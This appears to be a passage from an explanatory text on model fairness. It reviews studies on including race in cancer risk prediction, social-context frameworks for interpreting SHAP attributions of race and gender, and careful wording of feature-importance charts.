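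Removing race from a model gives readers one less bar on the chart to misinterpret, but it can make predictions worse for the people it is meant to protect. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, using data from 4,230 patients in southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer. Within three years the cancer returned in 9.5 percent of white patients and 12.5 to 13.8 percent of patients in the other groups. Doctors could use predictions of recurrence to decide whom to monitor closely.

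Without race as an input, the model's predictions for Black patients were too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 1.51 for Black patients. Adding race, and letting its weight vary with cancer stage, brought the slope to 1.09.

The researchers then treated patients with a predicted risk above 5 percent as high-risk. "Missed" is the share of patients with a recurrence whom the model marked low-risk, and "false alarms" is the share of patients without a recurrence whom it marked high-risk. Net benefit weighs the recurrences caught against the false alarms, as a percentage of the best possible result.

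| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False alarms, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

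Including race reduced the share of missed recurrences in every minority group, but it also gave those groups more false alarms. Net benefit fell slightly for Black patients. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely would have had a higher net benefit (67.5 percent) than using any of the models tested.

These percentages are based on small numbers of patients. About 76 Black patients had a recurrence, so the fall from 8.3 to 7.0 percent represents roughly one person. By the same calculation, the model with race missed about three fewer recurrences among Hispanic patients and five fewer among Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, but ten more among white patients. The overall share of missed recurrences hardly changed, at 7.2 percent without race and 7.3 percent with it. In this study, including race mostly changed which patients' recurrences the model missed. That may still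 be fairer, since the model without race missed a much larger share of recurrences in minority groups.

More elaborate uses of race did not help overall. When Khor and colleagues let the weight of every input vary by race, or fitted a separate model for each group, the models became worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) give a different reason for keeping race: other inputs may be less reliable for some groups. They studied 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69 percent of them Black. White participants who reported a family history of colorectal cancer had 1.74 times the odds of developing it within ten years. For Black participants the ratio was 0.98, so a reported history was almost no help in predicting their risk. Black participants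 were less likely to report a family history and more likely to say they did not know, even though they had a higher rate of cancer.

A made-up example shows how poor records can give race a weight. Suppose 20 percent of people in each of two groups have a family history of cancer. Their risk is 6 percent and everyone else's is 1 percent, so both groups have an average risk of 2 percent. Group B's records include every family history, but group A's include only half. Among people in group B with no recorded history, the risk is 1 percent. In group A, 10 of every 90 such people have a family history that the records missed, so the average risk is

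(10 × 6% + 80 × 1%) / 90 ≈ 1.6%

An accurate model would therefore predict a higher risk for someone in group A with no recorded history. The attribution for group membership reflects this missing information, but a reader could mistake it for a sign of biological weakness.

When Zink and colleagues added race to their model and let it change the weight of family history, Black participants rose from 66.1 to 74.4 percent of the half with the highest predicted risk. The model without race had underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race barely changed how well the model ranked Black participants by risk. It scored 0.611 with race and 0.608 without, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers warn that a race adjustment may not help if the model overfits or predicts a biased outcome, as the health-care algorithm that predicted costs did.

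A later study reached a similar conclusion about a model used to plan breast cancer screening. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (2025) found that predicted risks matched actual rates best in every group when the model included race and ethnicity. With these included, the model flagged a larger share of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer, but a smaller share of the Asian and white women who would.

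In other data, race adds little to prediction. In *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* (2024), an automatic procedure for choosing predictors did not select race. When the researchers included it anyway, the odds ratio for African American patients compared with European American patients was 1.08, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.54.

These results don't support a general rule for or against using race as an input. A team can fit the model with and without race, then report the errors for each group and the number of people affected. It then has to judge whether a missed case is worse than a false alarm, which depends on what happens to people after the prediction.

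### Interpreting with social context

In *A Genealogical Approach to Algorithmic Bias*, Ziosi, Watson and Floridi (2024) want teams to use attributions to investigate the social conditions behind a model's bias. They sort explanation methods by Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", whose rungs are observing, intervening and imagining what would have happened otherwise. For each rung, they raise an objection and suggest a more modest use.

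| Rung | Question about a category such as gender | Objection | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational (marginal, conditional and asymmetric Shapley values) | Does it have an unfair association with the outcome? | Gender is not separable from income, marital status and education | An "evidential observation" that prompts further investigation |
| Interventional (causal and do-Shapley values, Shapley Flow) | Would changing it change the outcome? | The question makes the person responsible for changing | A recommendation to the developers |
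| Counterfactual | Would this person's outcome have been different? | Two people of different genders are never the same in every other respect | An account of the conditions that led to different treatment |

Suppose a chart shows that gender affected a woman's credit score. Under this approach, the bank would treat the chart as a lead and use causal methods or talk to the people affected to find out what role gender played. If the bank discovers that career breaks lower women's scores, it would reconsider how its model treats career breaks instead of advising the woman to change jobs.

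Ziosi and colleagues end with three recommendations. Developers should state which questions about fairness a method can answer. People who suffer discrimination should not bear sole responsibility for correcting it. Explanations should describe the conditions that produce discrimination, not just one main cause.

The idea of an "evidential observation" is useful, but the ladder is too coarse to show how a number should be interpreted. For example, it puts causal Shapley values and do-Shapley values on the same rung, although only do-Shapley values can explain an outcome in the world. A report therefore needs to name the outcome being explained as well as the method.

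Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, propose "socio-structural explanations", which describe how institutions, norms and resources contribute to a model's output. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides in advance that only one student in a class of 50 will get an A, and Mary gets it. A full explanation must mention both that Mary wrote the best exam and that the teacher allowed only one A. Saying that she wrote a thoughtful and original exam isn't enough, because several students could have done that.

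They also use Haslanger's contrast between three explanations for women's lower earnings. Women might be naturally less capable, they might choose motherhood over well-paid careers, or institutions and norms might put them at a disadvantage. The attribution for gender in a model of pay could be the same in all three cases.

In Smart and Kasirzadeh's invented hiring example, a model recommends a man over a woman for an executive job. SHAP shows that his ten years of leadership experience add 0.4 to his score, while her seven years add 0.2. Auditors then find that 85 percent of the executives in the training data were men, and that the model subtracts 0.1 for each year of a long career gap. Forty percent of the women have such gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10 percent of the men, whose gaps average one year. The penalty therefore lowers women's scores by an average of 0.10 and men's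 by 0.01.

These findings suggest changes that the SHAP values alone would not. The company could limit the credit for continuous experience, or ask a person to review candidates whom the model ranks low because of a gap. But such an explanation takes evidence, sociological expertise, time and an employer willing to pay for it. A team that writes "this reflects discrimination" under a chart without investigating has made another unsupported causal claim, even if it is more plausible than one about women's abilities.

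### Fixing the model or changing society

A team that has found a likely source of a disparity needs to decide who can act on it. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) uses explanations to distinguish faults in a system from injustice in society. Under its framework, a team checks whether a decision relies on an identity category or a proxy for it, whether this use misrepresents reality, and whether any misrepresentation results from structural inequality.

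They base the distinction on work by Paola Lopez, who studied an algorithm designed for Austria's public employment service. It predicted job seekers' chances of finding work, and only people with chances between 25 and 66 percent received support. Being a woman or having care responsibilities lowered the prediction. The system recorded everyone as male or female, although Austrian law also recognises non-binary people. Developers could correct those categories, but if women did have worse chances in the labour market, a more accurate model would still predict them. Lopez suggests using such predictions to expose inequality rather than to give disadvantaged people less help.

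Fahimi and colleagues apply the framework to two fictional SHAP explanations. A job applicant learns that attending an all-female college was among the main reasons for her rejection. This could support a legal complaint, and the company could rebalance its training data. A loan applicant learns that not having a real estate loan counted against her. They regard this input as a legitimate sign of financial reliability that also reflects women's historically unequal access to property, an inequality that changing the algorithm would not remove.

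The distinction discourages a bank from treating a social problem as a coding error. But the SHAP chart can't show whether a model reflects society accurately, and the loan applicant would need outside knowledge to recognise the link with gender. Fahimi and colleagues also admit that the categories overlap. Women were rare in technology jobs, so someone could say the hiring model accurately reflects an unjust industry. A company might use this argument to avoid responsibility, although the authors say that finding a societal bias can be a reason not to use a system. They have not yet tested the framework with companies or the people affected.

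### Wording, charts and participation

Words such as "driver", "determinant", "protective" and "risk factor" can turn an accurate chart into a causal claim. "Input" and "predictor" are safer, as long as the writer also states that the outcome is the model's prediction. In the salary experiment, a prominent note reduced the effect of misleading explanations, so a team should put its warning in the chart's title or caption.

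Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, suggest changing the design of feature importance charts. They cite research in which many data scientists trusted SHAP charts that they could not describe. Charts could include a reminder that correlated inputs are less separate than their bars make them appear, or show the attributions for those inputs as more uncertain. Hancox-Li and Kumar also propose unfamiliar or ambiguous designs to discourage quick conclusions. They do not test these ideas, and readers may interpret an ambiguous chart using their existing beliefs about a group. A specific label, such as "effect of the race entry on the model's score", seems safer.

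They also recommend involving marginalised people in designing explanations, because data scientists often lack experience of the situations that a model describes. Were and colleagues want affected communities to take part before, during and after a model is introduced. A former tenant, for example, might know that a landlord reports missed payments only in certain neighbourhoods, which an analyst working from the data alone could easily miss.

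Participation takes time and money, and a few representatives cannot speak for everyone in a group. A company can also hold meetings and ignore what participants say. Hancox-Li and Kumar warn that participation is not a cure-all. Participation is more likely to matter if people join while the team can still change the categories, the outcome or the decision to build the model.

### Rewriting a sentence about a SHAP chart

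Suppose the bank's report contains this sentence:

> Race was a major driver of default, with being Black increasing the risk by 5 percentage points.

"Driver" and "increasing the risk" are claims about why people default, but the analysis concerned only the model's predictions. "Being Black" refers to the borrowers, whereas the input was an entry that loan officers made on a form. The sentence also omits what the 5 points are relative to and which important variables the model lacked. If the bank used marginal SHAP values and averaged them over the borrowers recorded as Black, keeping the plus and minus signs, it could write:

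> For borrowers whom loan officers recorded as Black, the race entry raised the model's predicted probability of default by an average of 5 percentage points relative to its mean prediction (marginal SHAP). The model had no data on family wealth, and we did not investigate why race helped predict default.

If the bank knows that these borrowers also paid higher interest rates, it should say so beside the chart, but it should not claim that the rates caused the defaults unless it has tested that. A headline or slide could use a shorter version: "The model predicted more defaults when the form was marked 'Black', and we have not established why."
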